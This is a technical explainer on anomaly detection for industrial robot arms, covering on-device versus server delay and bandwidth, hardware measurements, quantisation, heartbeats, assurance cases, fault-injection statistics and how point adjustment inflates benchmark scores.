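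Antmicro, an engineering company, builds score smoothing into its open-source detection library for microcontrollers, mainly to keep one anomaly from raising several alarms. It also counts results by event, because an anomaly usually spans many samples. One early flag is often enough, and late flags are of little use even if they cover every sample. An engineer can detect both sudden faults and gradual wear by running two rules on the same scores. For collisions and dropped parts, the first rule raises an alarm when a single window exceeds a very high threshold. For wear, the second uses a lower threshold but requires high scores over many cycles.

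## What on-device detection saves in delay and data, and what it costs

Running the detector on the robot removes the network trip from the delay between an event and its alarm, but the rest of the delay is often much longer. The saving in data is more dependable, because a robot that scores its own readings can send a few bytes instead of thousands. But the engineer has to fit the model into a small computer, and the raw readings are lost unless somebody arranges to keep them.

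### Where the time goes

The delay between an event and its alarm has four parts:

$$T = T_{\text{collect}} + T_{\text{compute}} + T_{\text{repeat}} + T_{\text{network}}.$$

$T_{\text{collect}}$ is the wait until a window contains enough abnormal samples to push its score over the threshold. $T_{\text{compute}}$ is the time to calculate the score. $T_{\text{repeat}}$ is the wait for further high scores if the alarm rule requires several. $T_{\text{network}}$ is the travel time of the data and the alarm.

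Suppose the example arm drops a part. Its detector scores a half-second window once a second, and the score exceeds the threshold if at least half of the window falls after the drop. The first such window ends between 0.25 and 1.25 seconds after the drop, or 0.75 seconds on average. A rule that requires three high scores in a row adds two seconds. Assume also that computing a score takes 30 milliseconds on the robot's computer and 5 milliseconds on a server, and that a message between them takes 10 milliseconds each way.

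| Part of the delay | Detector on a server | Detector on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting abnormal samples | 750 ms | 750 ms |
| Computing the score | 5 ms | 30 ms |
| Waiting for two more high scores | 2,000 ms | 2,000 ms |
| Network travel, both ways | 20 ms | none |
| Total | 2,775 ms | 2,780 ms |

With these assumptions, the on-device detector is 5 milliseconds slower, because the small computer's slower processing adds more time than avoiding the network trip saves. Scoring twice a second would save 1,250 milliseconds whether the detector runs on or off the device. It would also cover the half of every second that the example's settings leave unexamined, but it would double the number of windows that can cause a false alarm.

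Real networks are less steady than the table assumes. *Offload or Overload* (Pohland, Foukas and colleagues, 2026), a measurement study from Microsoft and UC Berkeley, found Wi-Fi delays of a few milliseconds on an idle network and tens of milliseconds on a busy one. Batching adds far more delay. If a robot uploads its readings once a minute, the average reading waits half a minute before it is sent. When the connection fails, a remote detector stops working while one on the robot continues, although its alarms still need the network to reach the control room.

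Network delay makes up a larger share of the total delay when an alarm has to come quickly. A collision detector might use a 20-millisecond window and raise an alarm after a single high score. Adding 20 milliseconds of network delay would nearly double the total, and the tip of an arm moving at one metre per second would travel 2 centimetres further.

### From 8.3 gigabytes to 1.4 megabytes

The example arm records 24 channels at 1,000 samples a second, and each number takes up 4 bytes:

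$$24 \times 1{,}000 \times 4 = 96{,}000 \text{ bytes per second}, \qquad 96{,}000 \times 86{,}400 \approx 8.3 \text{ GB per day}.$$

If the robot instead sends one 16-byte message a second, enough for the time, the score and a status code, the total is about 1.4 MB a day, or 6,000 times less.

The real ratio is lower because every message also carries addresses and other overhead. With 60 bytes of overhead per message, the scores take up 6.6 MB a day. That is still less than a thousandth of the raw stream, which has proportionally little overhead because it travels in large packets.

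Whether the saving matters depends on the connection and the number of robots. One arm's raw stream is only 0.77 megabits per second, which a wired factory network can carry easily. A hundred such arms produce 77 megabits per second, or about 300 terabytes a year, which costs money to move and store. Mascolini and colleagues argue that large plants can produce gigabytes per second, too much to process in the cloud (rented computers in a distant data centre), but they did not measure a cloud version of their detector.

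Many engineers would compromise by sending the raw data from around each alarm. Ten seconds of data from the example arm is 960 kilobytes. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the arm raises 873 alarms a day and sends about 840 MB, a tenth of the full stream. At a rate of 0.01%, it raises about 18 alarms a day and sends 17 MB. Frequent false alarms therefore reduce the bandwidth that on-device detection saves.

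### Measurements on a robot arm

Mascolini and colleagues connected two small Nvidia computers with GPUs to the sensors on their KUKA arm and ran VARADE and five other detectors on each. The Jetson Xavier NX has 6 processor cores and 16 GB of memory, and the Jetson AGX Orin has 12 cores and 32 GB. The times below are the intervals between scores, calculated from the reported number of scores per second.

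| Detector | Xavier NX: time per score | Xavier NX: power | AGX Orin: time per score | AGX Orin: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-tree forecaster | 49 ms | 6.1 W | 23 ms | 9.7 W |
| VARADE | 67 ms | 6.3 W | 38 ms | 10.2 W |
| Recurrent forecaster | 192 ms | 11.3 W | 115 ms | 11.1 W |
| Isolation forest | 219 ms | 5.8 W | 93 ms | 9.2 W |
| Autoencoder | 445 ms | 6.0 W | 233 ms | 10.2 W |
| Nearest neighbours | 896 ms | 7.2 W | 210 ms | 16.9 W |
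| Board idle | | 5.9 W | | 7.5 W |

Only the decision-tree forecaster was faster than VARADE, and it was much worse at telling collisions from normal movement. VARADE's advantage over the autoencoder is clear on both boards. The small power differences on the Xavier NX are less meaningful because other software was probably running during the baseline measurement. The idle board's GPU was recorded as 52% busy, and the board drew slightly more power when idle than when running the isolation forest.

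The sensors deliver a reading every 5 milliseconds, so about 13 new readings arrive while the Xavier NX computes one VARADE score. The reading being forecast therefore arrives before the forecast is ready. This matters less for VARADE than for an ordinary forecaster, because VARADE computes its score without the actual reading.

The team reported how many scores VARADE computes per second, but not how soon after each collision an alarm would have come. VARADE's window covers about 2.6 seconds, but an alarm can come sooner because a collision enters the window with its first abnormal sample. The delay depends far more on how quickly the variance rises than on the 67 milliseconds of computing.

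### Measurements on microcontrollers and a Jetson Nano

Angioli and colleagues used much smaller hardware, a NUCLEO-F401RE board with an 84 MHz processor, 96 KB of working memory and 512 KB of flash memory for the program and model. They compared their ring-shaped reservoir with the benchmark's autoencoder on the toy-car recordings.

| Model and input | Time per input | Estimated energy | Flash memory | AUROC |
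|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, 640 numbers | 24.51 ms | 1,828 µJ | 270 KB | 0.860 |
| Reservoir, 640 numbers | 3.55 ms | 264 µJ | 176 KB | 0.897 |
| Reservoir, 32 numbers | 0.32 ms | 24 µJ | 24 KB | 0.869 |

The study's headline speedup of 75.9 times compares the first row with the last. With identical inputs, the reservoir was 6.9 times faster. The remaining factor of 11 came from shrinking the reservoir's input. The autoencoder couldn't use a smaller input without falling below the benchmark's accuracy target. Both comparisons are fair if it's clear which is meant.

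The energy figures add no independent evidence, because Angioli and colleagues calculated them by multiplying each running time by the chip's power consumption from its datasheet, so the energy ratio equals the time ratio. They also followed the benchmark's rules in converting the sound into frequency bands on another computer, and did not time that step. A finished product would have to do this conversion on the chip. A new input arrives every 32 milliseconds. The small reservoir uses 1% of that time, but the autoencoder uses 77%, leaving about 7 milliseconds for the conversion and everything else.

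The reservoir takes a third of a millisecond to compute each step, but its alarm can still be slow. It computes its score from its state at the end of about 6.4 seconds of sound, so a fault in the first second isn't scored until more than five seconds later.

These timings suggest that such a chip could keep up with the example arm. The arm has 24 channels, fewer than the small reservoir's 32 inputs, so a step should take no more than 0.32 milliseconds. At 1,000 steps a second, that is at most a third of the chip's time. Updating a randomly connected reservoir and calculating a distance at every step would be too slow, because it took 1.10 milliseconds. Nobody has yet shown how well the small reservoir detects faults in robot data.

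Kayan, Heartfield and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time anomaly detection for industrial robotic arms using edge computing*, monitored industrial arms with external motion sensors and ran two kinds of small neural network on a Nicla Sense ME, a very low-power Arduino board. They recorded 26 hours of data while the arm picked up and placed objects, painted and drove screws, including staged anomalies such as collisions and altered joint speeds. The system took 10 readings a second and needed 250 milliseconds per decision with its Bluetooth radio on. To achieve this, the team had to cut the networks to a minimal design and modify the source code to reduce memory use and the load from the radio.

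A detector that takes 10 readings a second has a one-in-five chance of taking one during a knock that lasts 20 milliseconds, so it mostly depends on what follows the knock, such as vibration or a displaced joint. Two or three more readings arrive while it makes each decision. The sampling rate and decision time matter little for faults that last for seconds.

The multi-scale autoencoder that Wani and Sarangi published in July 2026 falls between these sizes. It has 97,000 parameters and takes up 425 KB, while the three neural detectors they compared it with take up 1.1 to 13 MB. They report that on a Jetson Nano it cut computing time ninefold and halved power consumption. The timing includes moving data to and from the GPU, which many studies leave out, but it is an average of only ten runs. Part of the gain may come from shorter windows, since their model processed 64 samples at a time and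 one competitor processed 144 to 288.

Their design handles a single channel, and they tested it on data such as taxi passenger counts and server loads. The example arm would need 24 copies, about 10 MB in all, and none of them would detect a broken relation between two channels.

### Why a slow remote system proves little

Published delays for other robot monitors range from milliseconds to many seconds. Sotomi, Kodi and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, built a system that photographs a corridor, describes the picture in words, marks its salient regions and asks a large language model whether it shows a hazard. The description step and the language model ran on external services. In 125 trials, the answer came 2.5 to 25.2 seconds after the picture, with an average of 6.0 seconds. The robot took a picture every five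 seconds, so almost five more seconds could pass between a hazard appearing and the robot photographing it.

Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Robot-WATCHDOG*, also used a camera, but ran everything on a local desktop graphics card, an Nvidia RTX 3090. Their system identifies the objects on a table once, which takes 7 seconds, and then tracks them. Processing each video frame took 29.7 milliseconds, including about 23 for tracking. The system can detect that a robot has put a cup in the wrong place, a mistake that may not show in the joint signals.

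The systems differ in task, model and hardware as well as location, so we can't tell how much of the 200-fold difference between 6 seconds and 30 milliseconds comes from computing locally. One system interprets a whole scene in words, and another measures how known objects move. VARADE does neither, since it has only motion and power readings.

Sotomi and colleagues even credit moving the work off the robot's Raspberry Pi with making their system faster. An earlier version averaged 20 seconds over 88 samples. These times aren't directly comparable either, because they timed the earlier version from the start of the software and the later one from the taking of the picture, and they also changed how the system was triggered. Still, a language model is far too large to run well on a Raspberry Pi, so the added network delay is a small drawback for such a model.

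### When a server is the better place

Pohland and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of hardware by running the same models on several computers. They studied mobile robots that map a room, plan, navigate and handle objects. The models for these jobs and the operating system together needed about 50 GB of memory, more than the 32 GB on their Jetson AGX Orin. Building a map took almost five times as long on the Orin as on an A100, a data-centre GPU.

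In one test, $\pi_{0.5}$, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements, had two small robot arms pass a roll of tape from one to the other and put it in a box. The model took about 60 milliseconds to produce a batch of movements on the A100, 144 on a Jetson Thor (a newer and larger board for robots) and 440 on the Orin. The arms succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts with both the A100 and the Thor, but in only 6 of 20 with the Orin. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference. With the Orin, the arms used up their planned movements before new ones arrived, so they kept stopping and starting.

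Sharing a server also cuts costs. One A100 produced movements for four robots together in 158 milliseconds, close to the time each would get from its own Jetson Thor. Using a server also saves battery power, since the larger onboard computers drained batteries up to 160% faster. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) supports the use of servers with results from similar models. It reports that a nearby server reached over Wi-Fi 7 answered up to three times faster than a Thor on the robot, including network time.

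Offloading can suffer from network delay and limited bandwidth. When Pohland and colleagues added a delay averaging 10 milliseconds each way to a weaker server's connection, success at the tape task fell from 80% to 70%. If they again made 20 attempts, that is a drop from 16 successes to 14, which could easily be chance. The bandwidth problem is more certain. Lossless video from three cameras took about 100 megabits per second, so a few dozen robots could fill a network. Compression that discards detail cut the traffic but made the robots less accurate. *Beyond Link Quality* (2026), which studies robots connected by private 5G, proposes deciding whether to offload each request separately, because the better choice can change with the server's load, the radio's state and the robot's power mode.

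Little of this carries over to a small anomaly detector. The case for offloading depends on models that are too large for the robot, and a 24 KB reservoir is about two million times smaller than the 50 GB that Pohland and colleagues needed. Moving the detector off the robot wouldn't save much battery either. One of their robots, the Stretch 3, has a 216 watt-hour battery and uses 30 watts for its sensors and motors. They assumed the offloaded version would use a Raspberry Pi that only sends data and draws about 6 watts, which gives 6 hours of operation. A Jetson Xavier NX running VARADE draws 6.3 watts, which also gives about 6 hours. A robot could sensibly run its large vision models on a server and keep the small detector on board, where it would still work if the connection dropped.

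### Rounded numbers and smaller models

To fit a neural network into a small chip, engineers often store its numbers in 8 bits each instead of 32, a step called quantisation. A common version picks a step size $s$ and stores each number $x$ as a whole number of steps:

$$q = \operatorname{round}(x/s), \qquad -127 \le q \le 127, \qquad \tilde{x} = s\,q.$$

The chip calculates with $q$, which stands for the value $\tilde{x}$. Storing the model's numbers in 8 bits cuts the memory they need to a quarter, and many chips calculate faster with 8-bit numbers.

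Rounding can weaken an anomaly detector by clipping extreme readings or obscuring small faults, and widening the range to reduce the first problem worsens the second. If the range covers standardised readings from −4 to 4, the step is $s = 4/127 \approx 0.03$, and rounding adds an average squared error of about $s^2/12 \approx 0.00008$, which is negligible. But a reading of 10, perhaps from a jammed joint, is stored as 4, so the model receives a much milder version of the fault. Widening the range to ±40 preserves that reading but makes the step ten times larger and raises the squared error a hundredfold, to about 0.008. If a normal window has a reconstruction error of 0.01, rounding nearly doubles it, and small faults become harder to distinguish from normal data. The engineer can keep the narrow range and still catch extreme values by checking the original readings against simple limits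 before rounding.

In Angioli and colleagues' results, quantisation lowered the autoencoder's AUROC from 0.903 to 0.860, just above the benchmark's target of 0.85. With 32 frequency bands instead of 128, the full-precision version scored 0.820 and the 8-bit version 0.751. Because the loss varies with the input even for one design, the compressed model needs its own test and threshold. The reservoir was small enough to avoid this loss. At 4 bytes per number, its distance matrix takes 16 KB and its input matrix 8 KB.

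Memory limits also rule out some methods. On the toy-car recordings, the best of the other methods modelled normal sound as 128 Gaussian (bell-shaped) clusters and scored 0.849, almost the target. But its parameters took up about 650 KB, more than the board's flash memory could hold. The nearest-neighbour method needed 7 GB.

### Competing with the control software

A detector that shares a computer with the robot's controller can slow the controller down. The autoencoder on the NUCLEO board runs for 24.5 milliseconds at a time. If the same chip also had to send a joint target every millisecond and couldn't interrupt the autoencoder, it would miss 24 in a row. Real-time operating systems prevent this by letting urgent tasks interrupt less urgent ones, but someone has to set the priorities and check them under full load.

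Programs still compete for computing time on more powerful hardware. On both Jetson boards, nearest neighbours kept the main processor over 90% busy, leaving little capacity for other programs. When Pohland and colleagues ran $\pi_{0.5}$ and a mapping program together on an A100, $\pi_{0.5}$ took 75% longer to produce movements if the two programs took turns and 230% longer if both ran without limits. In their navigation test, a small Jetson board updated its obstacle map about as fast on average as larger ones, but its slowest updates took up to half a second, and the robot avoided the obstacle in only 70% of attempts instead of all of them.

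The safest arrangement is a separate board with its own sensors, which Mascolini and colleagues chose after their queries made the arm stutter. This costs more and adds a part that can fail, but a crashed or overloaded detector can't delay the arm.

### Raw data that nobody keeps

A detector that sends only scores leaves little to investigate afterwards. If the example arm reports a score of 31 at 14:05 and a technician finds nothing wrong, the technician can't tell from a 16-byte message whether the alarm was false. The raw window could show this, but the detector has already overwritten it. The NUCLEO board's entire working memory would hold one second of the arm's readings.

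Adding storage is cheap. A 64 GB memory card that overwrites its oldest readings holds more than seven days of the arm's raw data, and staff can copy the relevant part after an alarm or a breakdown. They have to do so within the week, however, and the card can't hold a full record of slow wear, which takes months to develop.

If the robot saves data only around alarms, the recordings include every false alarm and every anomaly the detector caught, but none that it missed. An engineer who estimates the miss rate from them will always get zero. Saving some randomly chosen stretches as well avoids this bias, and changes in the robot's normal behaviour are another reason to send back some raw data. At ten seconds of raw data per hour, the random stretches add 23 MB a day to the example arm's traffic.

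## Showing that the detector works: claims, tests and their limits

A detector that runs fast enough for the arm can still raise the wrong alarms. Showing that it works starts with a written claim about which failures it should catch, how quickly, and with how many false alarms. That claim should depend mostly on what happens after an alarm.

### What the alarm is for

If the example arm's alarm only sends a message to the maintenance team, a false alarm wastes a technician's visit and a miss leads to an unplanned repair. It is enough to claim that the detector warns of most worn gears some days ahead and that most of its messages are worth reading. If the alarm slows the arm, every false alarm reduces output, so the false alarm rate needs a tighter limit. An alarm that stops the arm also needs a limit on delay, because if the arm stops two seconds after a part falls, it may already have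 driven the next part into the fallen one.

The demands on the detector are much stricter if people's safety depends on the stop, and safety engineers then set a target for dangerous failures per hour. *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) lists targets for cars that range from one failure in 100,000 hours to one in 100 million. Suppose that once a week the example arm hits something it must stop for. A detector with a 1% miss rate would fail to react about once in 16,800 hours, six times as often as the most lenient target allows. Few detectors in the research literature have a miss rate that low.

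### Why safety functions stay separate

A conventional safety function is simple enough for engineers to list the ways it can fail. In the example cell, a switch on the fence door cuts power to the motors through its own circuit, and a speed monitor stops the arm if a joint moves too fast. The possible faults include a broken wire, a stuck contact and a lost supply voltage. Engineers can't make such a list for a neural network. Ranjbar and colleagues point out that learned components have no formal guarantees, and that the data contain few examples of rare failures, which makes the models less reliable in critical cases.

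An anomaly detector also measures how unusual data is, not how dangerous a situation is. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review of run-time monitors, criticises researchers who treat unusual data as unsafe and familiar data as safe. A robot can be safe in a situation it has never met. Mistaking familiar data for safety is worse, because a person standing within reach of the example arm changes none of its 24 channels until the arm touches the person.

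Another problem is that one fault can disable both the detector and the protective stop if they share a computer, power supply or joint sensor. Engineers therefore usually let the detector request an extra stop but do not let it delay, cancel or reset the protective one. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report from two international standards bodies, covers this use of conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment, as well as AI inside a safety function and AI as a design tool. It offers only guidance, but binding requirements are in preparation as TS 22440. The project description, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, pairs these requirements with the existing functional safety standards. The part with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

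People can come to rely on the detector even with separate circuits. If a plant raises the arm's speed because it expects the detector to catch a collision, the detector is serving a safety function without evidence that it can. This doesn't settle whether it is legally a safety component. Extra stops can also cause harm, because an arm that halts while pressing someone's hand against the tray may keep pressing.

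### When the detector itself fails

Antmicro's library for microcontrollers runs detection in the background and calls a function in the main program when it finds an anomaly. A program that relied on this call alone couldn't tell a healthy arm from a crashed detector, because neither triggers the call.

The usual remedy is a heartbeat, a short message that the detector sends at fixed intervals even when nothing is wrong. The 16-byte message that the example arm sends each second can serve as one. If three in a row are missing, the operator's screen should show "monitoring lost" instead of a green light. Many chips also have a watchdog timer, a circuit that restarts the chip unless the program resets the timer regularly. Both work only if the scoring step itself sends the heartbeat and resets the timer. If a separate communications task sends the heartbeat, it can keep sending the last score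 for weeks after the scoring has hung.

The detector can fail while its software keeps running. A loose cable can freeze a channel at its last value, or a technician can load the model for a different program. Real scores fluctuate, so a score that stays exactly the same for ten seconds is suspicious. At the start of each shift, the detector can score a stored window of anomalous data and compare the result with the known answer. This checks the model and the arithmetic but not the sensors. The arm can make a fixed movement with a known extra weight to check those as well.

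Silent failures can cause more missed anomalies than the model's errors do. Suppose the example detector misses 1% of anomalies while it runs, but hangs once a month and stays down for an average of three and a half days before somebody notices. It is then down almost 12% of the time and misses about one anomaly in eight. Adding a heartbeat, a regular signal that shows the detector is still running, would reduce this figure much more than improving the model would.

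The right response to a lost heartbeat depends on the purpose of the alarm. If the alarm informs maintenance, the arm can carry on while somebody restarts the detector. If the plant relies on it to prevent expensive jams, the arm should either slow down or finish its cycle and wait.

### Building the assurance case

An assurance case is a structured, auditable set of arguments, supported by evidence, that a system meets requirements such as safety or security. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) gives a similar definition. For machine learning, many later projects use the method in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), which has six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, model learning, model verification and deployment. Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation,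 a diagram that links each claim to its supporting claims and evidence.

The full AMLAS process takes a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the process to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, counts 34 pieces of evidence in it. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for the effort needed to produce this evidence and for focusing on development more than operation. The same chain of questions applies to a maintenance alarm, though it doesn't need 34 pieces of evidence.

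The top claim should be specific. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends naming the versions of the system and model, the tasks, the machine and its tools, the operating conditions and the criteria for acceptable risk. For the example arm, the claim might be that detector version 3.1 reports at least 90% of dropped parts within two seconds and raises no more than one false alarm a day. The claim would cover the arm in cell 4, running program 12 with parts of 2 to 4 kilograms at 5 to 35 °C. Six steps support this claim.

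| Step | What has to be true | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The alarm has a purpose, and staff know how to respond | List of failures to catch, with the cost of a miss and of a false alarm |
| Operating conditions | The stated limits match how the plant will use the arm | Programs, part weights, speeds and temperatures, confirmed by the operator |
| Data | The recordings cover those conditions and contain no hidden faults | Hours recorded under each condition; inspection and maintenance records |
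| Model | Scores and threshold meet the claim on new data | Results for each failure and condition, from testers who did not build the model |
| Compiled version | The program on the chip raises the same alarms as the tested model | Side-by-side scores; timing and memory use under full load |
| Installed system | Staff get the alarm in time, on this arm in this cell | Staged faults, a trial period, and tests with the detector switched off |

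The data step often fails because the declared conditions are wider than the recorded ones. Suppose an engineer makes all the recordings in June, at 20 to 28 °C. A winter morning at 6 °C is within the declared conditions, but the recordings include nothing like it. Hodge and colleagues distinguish this gap from a region where data exist but the model has learned them badly, such as a fast return movement that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly. New recordings close the winter gap, but the return movement may need a different model. A heatwave at 40 °C is outside the declared conditions, so the assurance case does not cover it.

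Counting the combinations of operating conditions helps show where test data is missing. Three part weights, two speeds and three temperature bands give 18 situations, and recording 20 minutes in each takes six hours. *CUBICS* (2026) divides a machine's operating conditions this way and estimates a component's performance separately in each situation. The data can come from shadow mode, in which the component runs on the real machine but its output has no safety-relevant effect. For the example detector, a month in shadow mode would give a realistic false alarm rate without interrupting production. It would reveal little about missed faults, since few real faults happen in a month and staff may not notice all of them.

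### Checking the compiled version

Developers usually test the model on a desktop computer, but the chip runs a converted version, often with rounded numbers. Feeding the same windows to both versions and comparing their scores and alarms checks the conversion directly. The windows should cover normal operation, staged faults and extreme readings, and many should score near the threshold, where a small rounding error can change the decision.

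High overall agreement can hide a serious difference. Suppose the original model flags 10 of 100,000 normal windows, and the compiled one flags the same 10 plus another 15. The two agree on 99.985% of windows, but the compiled model's false alarm rate is 2.5 times as high, at 0.025% instead of 0.01%. The comparison on staged faults should likewise count the alarms that appear or disappear. If the difference is too large, the engineer can reset the threshold using scores from the compiled version and repeat the tests.

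Antmicro's tools can run the compiled program on a simulated microcontroller. A script feeds recorded data to the simulated sensors, and the software reports the share of faults detected, the false alarm rate and the average delay. Developers can therefore repeat the test after every software change without physical circuit boards. The script doesn't reproduce a real robot's late messages, loose connectors or busy processor, so the detector still needs to be tested once it is installed on the robot.

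Evidence from different steps may overlap. If an engineer sets the threshold with the same recordings later used to measure false alarms, the second result adds almost nothing. Tests in simulation and on a laboratory arm can also rest on the same wrong assumption about friction. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering such dependence. The assurance case also goes out of date as models, data and conditions change. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes ways to link operational monitoring to renewed evidence.

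### How many false alarms a day

Suppose the example detector makes ten decisions a second instead of one, with a false alarm rate of 0.01%:

$$10 \times 86{,}400 = 864{,}000 \text{ decisions a day}, \qquad 864{,}000 \times 0.0001 \approx 86 \text{ false alarms a day}.$$

That is an interruption every 17 minutes. To meet the claim of one false alarm a day, the rate has to be about 0.0001%, or one in a million.

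Staff may receive fewer alarms than there are flagged windows, because overlapping windows tend to cross the threshold together. If a single jolt typically pushes five windows in a row over the threshold, 86 flagged windows amount to about 17 alarms. The claim should therefore limit the number of alarms staff receive per day, and the test should measure that number.

### What 300 caught faults prove

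For the miss rate, engineers need faults, and since real ones are rare they stage them. This is fault injection. Suppose the detector catches all of $n$ injected faults. If its true miss rate is $p$ and the faults are independent, the chance of that result is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit with 95% confidence is the value of $p$ that would make a perfect result only 5% likely:

$$(1-p)^{n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

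With no misses in 300 faults, the limit is 0.99%. One miss raises it to about 1.6%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 faults without a miss.

The same rule works for time. If an event doesn't happen during a test of length $T$, its rate is below $3/T$ with 95% confidence, provided the rate is constant. Three days without a false alarm therefore support a claim of at most one a day, which a plant can easily test. A claim of at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours would require 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without one. The strictest of the car targets would require 34,000 years, so no manufacturer can support a safety function with this kind of test.

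### Why injected faults fall short

The 1% figure depends on the test faults being independent and resembling the faults that will occur in service, but real tests seldom meet these two conditions.

Dropping the same can from the same height 300 times is closer to repeating one test than to running 300 different tests. The test runs in the voraus-AD dataset contain 755 anomalies but only 12 types of anomaly. An engineer estimating how often the detector will miss a new type of fault therefore has, in effect, 12 observations. Even if the detector caught all 12 types, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of types it misses would be 22%.

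Choosing the wrong faults to inject is a bigger problem. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of sudden drops and 20% of slow slips. If all 300 injected faults are sudden drops, there is a 74% chance that it catches every one, and the engineer will report a miss rate below 1%. In a plant where half the real losses are slow slips and the other half are sudden drops, the same detector misses about 10% of losses. People tend to stage faults that are dramatic, quick to set up and harmless to the robot, and avoid those that would ruin a gearbox each time.

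The method of injecting faults also affects the result. Engineers can run thousands of tests with little effort by editing recorded data, for example by adding a constant to one motor current or freezing a sensor. But a real extra load changes several currents and the position error, and later the temperature. Editing a single channel breaks relations that a real fault would preserve, so the edited fault may be easier to detect. Changing a controller setting, such as the payload weight, produces a consistent response across all channels, but covers only faults that such a setting can imitate. Physical injection, such as tying a weight to the arm or making a gripper open early, is the most realistic method but also the slowest.

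A sensible plan uses edited data to search for weak spots and physical faults to confirm the important ones. It also injects faults into the detector itself. A tester unplugs a sensor cable, kills the scoring program, fully loads the processor and delays messages, then checks what the operator's screen shows. These tests don't cover an opponent who looks for inputs that fool the model, which requires a different kind of test.

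### Three factory tasks, fourteen failures

The 2025 study by Grambow and colleagues shows how much detection results depend on the failure. They recorded three robot tasks at 500 samples a second: plugging cables into electric stoves using a learned control program, driving screws into the housing of a vehicle battery by following fixed positions, and polishing aluminium castings while regulating contact force. The team recorded 190 normal runs (20 of cabling, 140 of screwing and 30 of polishing) and 140 runs with staged failures, and trained a separate variational autoencoder for each task.

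| Task | Failure | AUROC | F1 score, threshold from normal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabling | Person pushes the robot's wrist | 1.00 | 54% |
| Cabling | No plug, or another object, in the gripper | 0.99 | 89% |
| Cabling | Plug rotated | 0.98 | 72% |
| Cabling | Connector of the wrong size | 0.98 | 71% |
| Cabling | Workpiece shifted | 0.78 | 21% |
| Screwing | Screwdriver misses the hole | 0.97 | 58% |
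| Screwing | Screw hole blocked | 0.96 | 67% |
| Screwing | No thread in the hole | 0.84 | 53% |
| Screwing | No screw | 0.52 | 77% |
| Polishing | Person pushes the robot's wrist | 0.93 | 39% |
| Polishing | Rigid obstacle in place of a defect | 0.71 | 56% |
| Polishing | Part displaced by less than 3 cm | 0.37 | 33% |
| Polishing | Surface too rough | 0.27 | 38% |
| Polishing | Sandpaper of the wrong grit | 0.14 | 44% |

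The paper's abstract reports an AUROC above 0.96 for cabling and screwing failures. This is true of six of the nine failures, if a rounded 0.96 counts. In polishing, the detector could reliably detect only a severe disturbance, a person pushing the robot. It missed most of the ordinary process faults, which a plant would presumably meet more often.

The missing-screw fault has the second-highest F1 score in the table, though its AUROC is close to random guessing. F1 doesn't count correctly ignored normal windows, so a detector that flags nearly everything can still score well. If 63% of the test windows were anomalous, a detector that flagged every window would have an F1 of 77%. Grambow and colleagues suspect that F1 gives false alarms too little weight. A cheap presence sensor at the screw dispenser would probably handle this fault better than an improved autoencoder.

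The team trained the polishing model on finished parts and planned for the robot to polish a rough part until the error fell below a threshold. The AUROC of 0.27 on rough surfaces means that rough areas tended to have lower errors than finished ones, so a robot following this rule would often stop too early.

The reported delays also need careful interpretation. The averages range from 0 to 182 milliseconds, but the thresholds were tuned on examples of each failure, which a new installation wouldn't have. The team attributes two of the zeros to inconsistent labels. A detector that is already raising an alarm when a fault begins also has a delay of zero, and several low delays coincide with low F1 scores, which the team attributes to false alarms.

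There were about ten runs of each failure. Even if the detector had caught all ten runs of one failure, the upper limit on its miss rate for that failure would still be 26%. A 43-second cabling run sampled 500 times a second yields over 20,000 windows, but they add little evidence because windows from the same run are nearly copies of each other.

In live use, the robot stopped at every alarm, including false ones caused by small changes in its starting position. The study therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that this kind of model can separate several gross assembly errors from normal runs on similar equipment. It doesn't yet support letting the model stop a production line unsupervised.

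### How point adjustment inflates scores

Suppliers and researchers often support their claims about a detector with results on public benchmarks, which are collections of recorded data with labelled anomalies. For years, the usual scoring method included a step called point adjustment. If the detector flags any reading within an anomaly, the scorer counts every reading in that anomaly as detected before calculating precision, recall and the F1 score.

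The idea behind this is reasonable, because one alarm during a fault may be all that staff need. But the adjustment counts hundreds of missed readings as detected, while each false alarm still counts as a single reading. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), it raises recall from 0.20 to 0.79 and F1 from 0.32 to 0.85 without any change to the detector.

A program that has learned nothing benefits most. Suppose it flags 1% of all readings at random, and each fault lasts 500 readings, half a second on the example arm. The chance that it flags at least one reading in a fault is

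$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.993.$$

Point adjustment therefore gives it a recall of 99.3%. If 5% of all readings belong to faults, its precision becomes

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.993}{0.05 \times 0.993 + 0.95 \times 0.01} \approx 0.84,$$

and its F1 score is 0.91. Without the adjustment it would be 0.017. On the example arm, this program would raise nearly ten false alarms a second.

The effect is just as large on real benchmarks. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) reports that random scores reached an F1 of 0.969 with point adjustment and 0.216 without it on SWaT, a dataset from a water treatment plant. Detectors with high published scores from that period may be good, but we can't tell from the scores alone.

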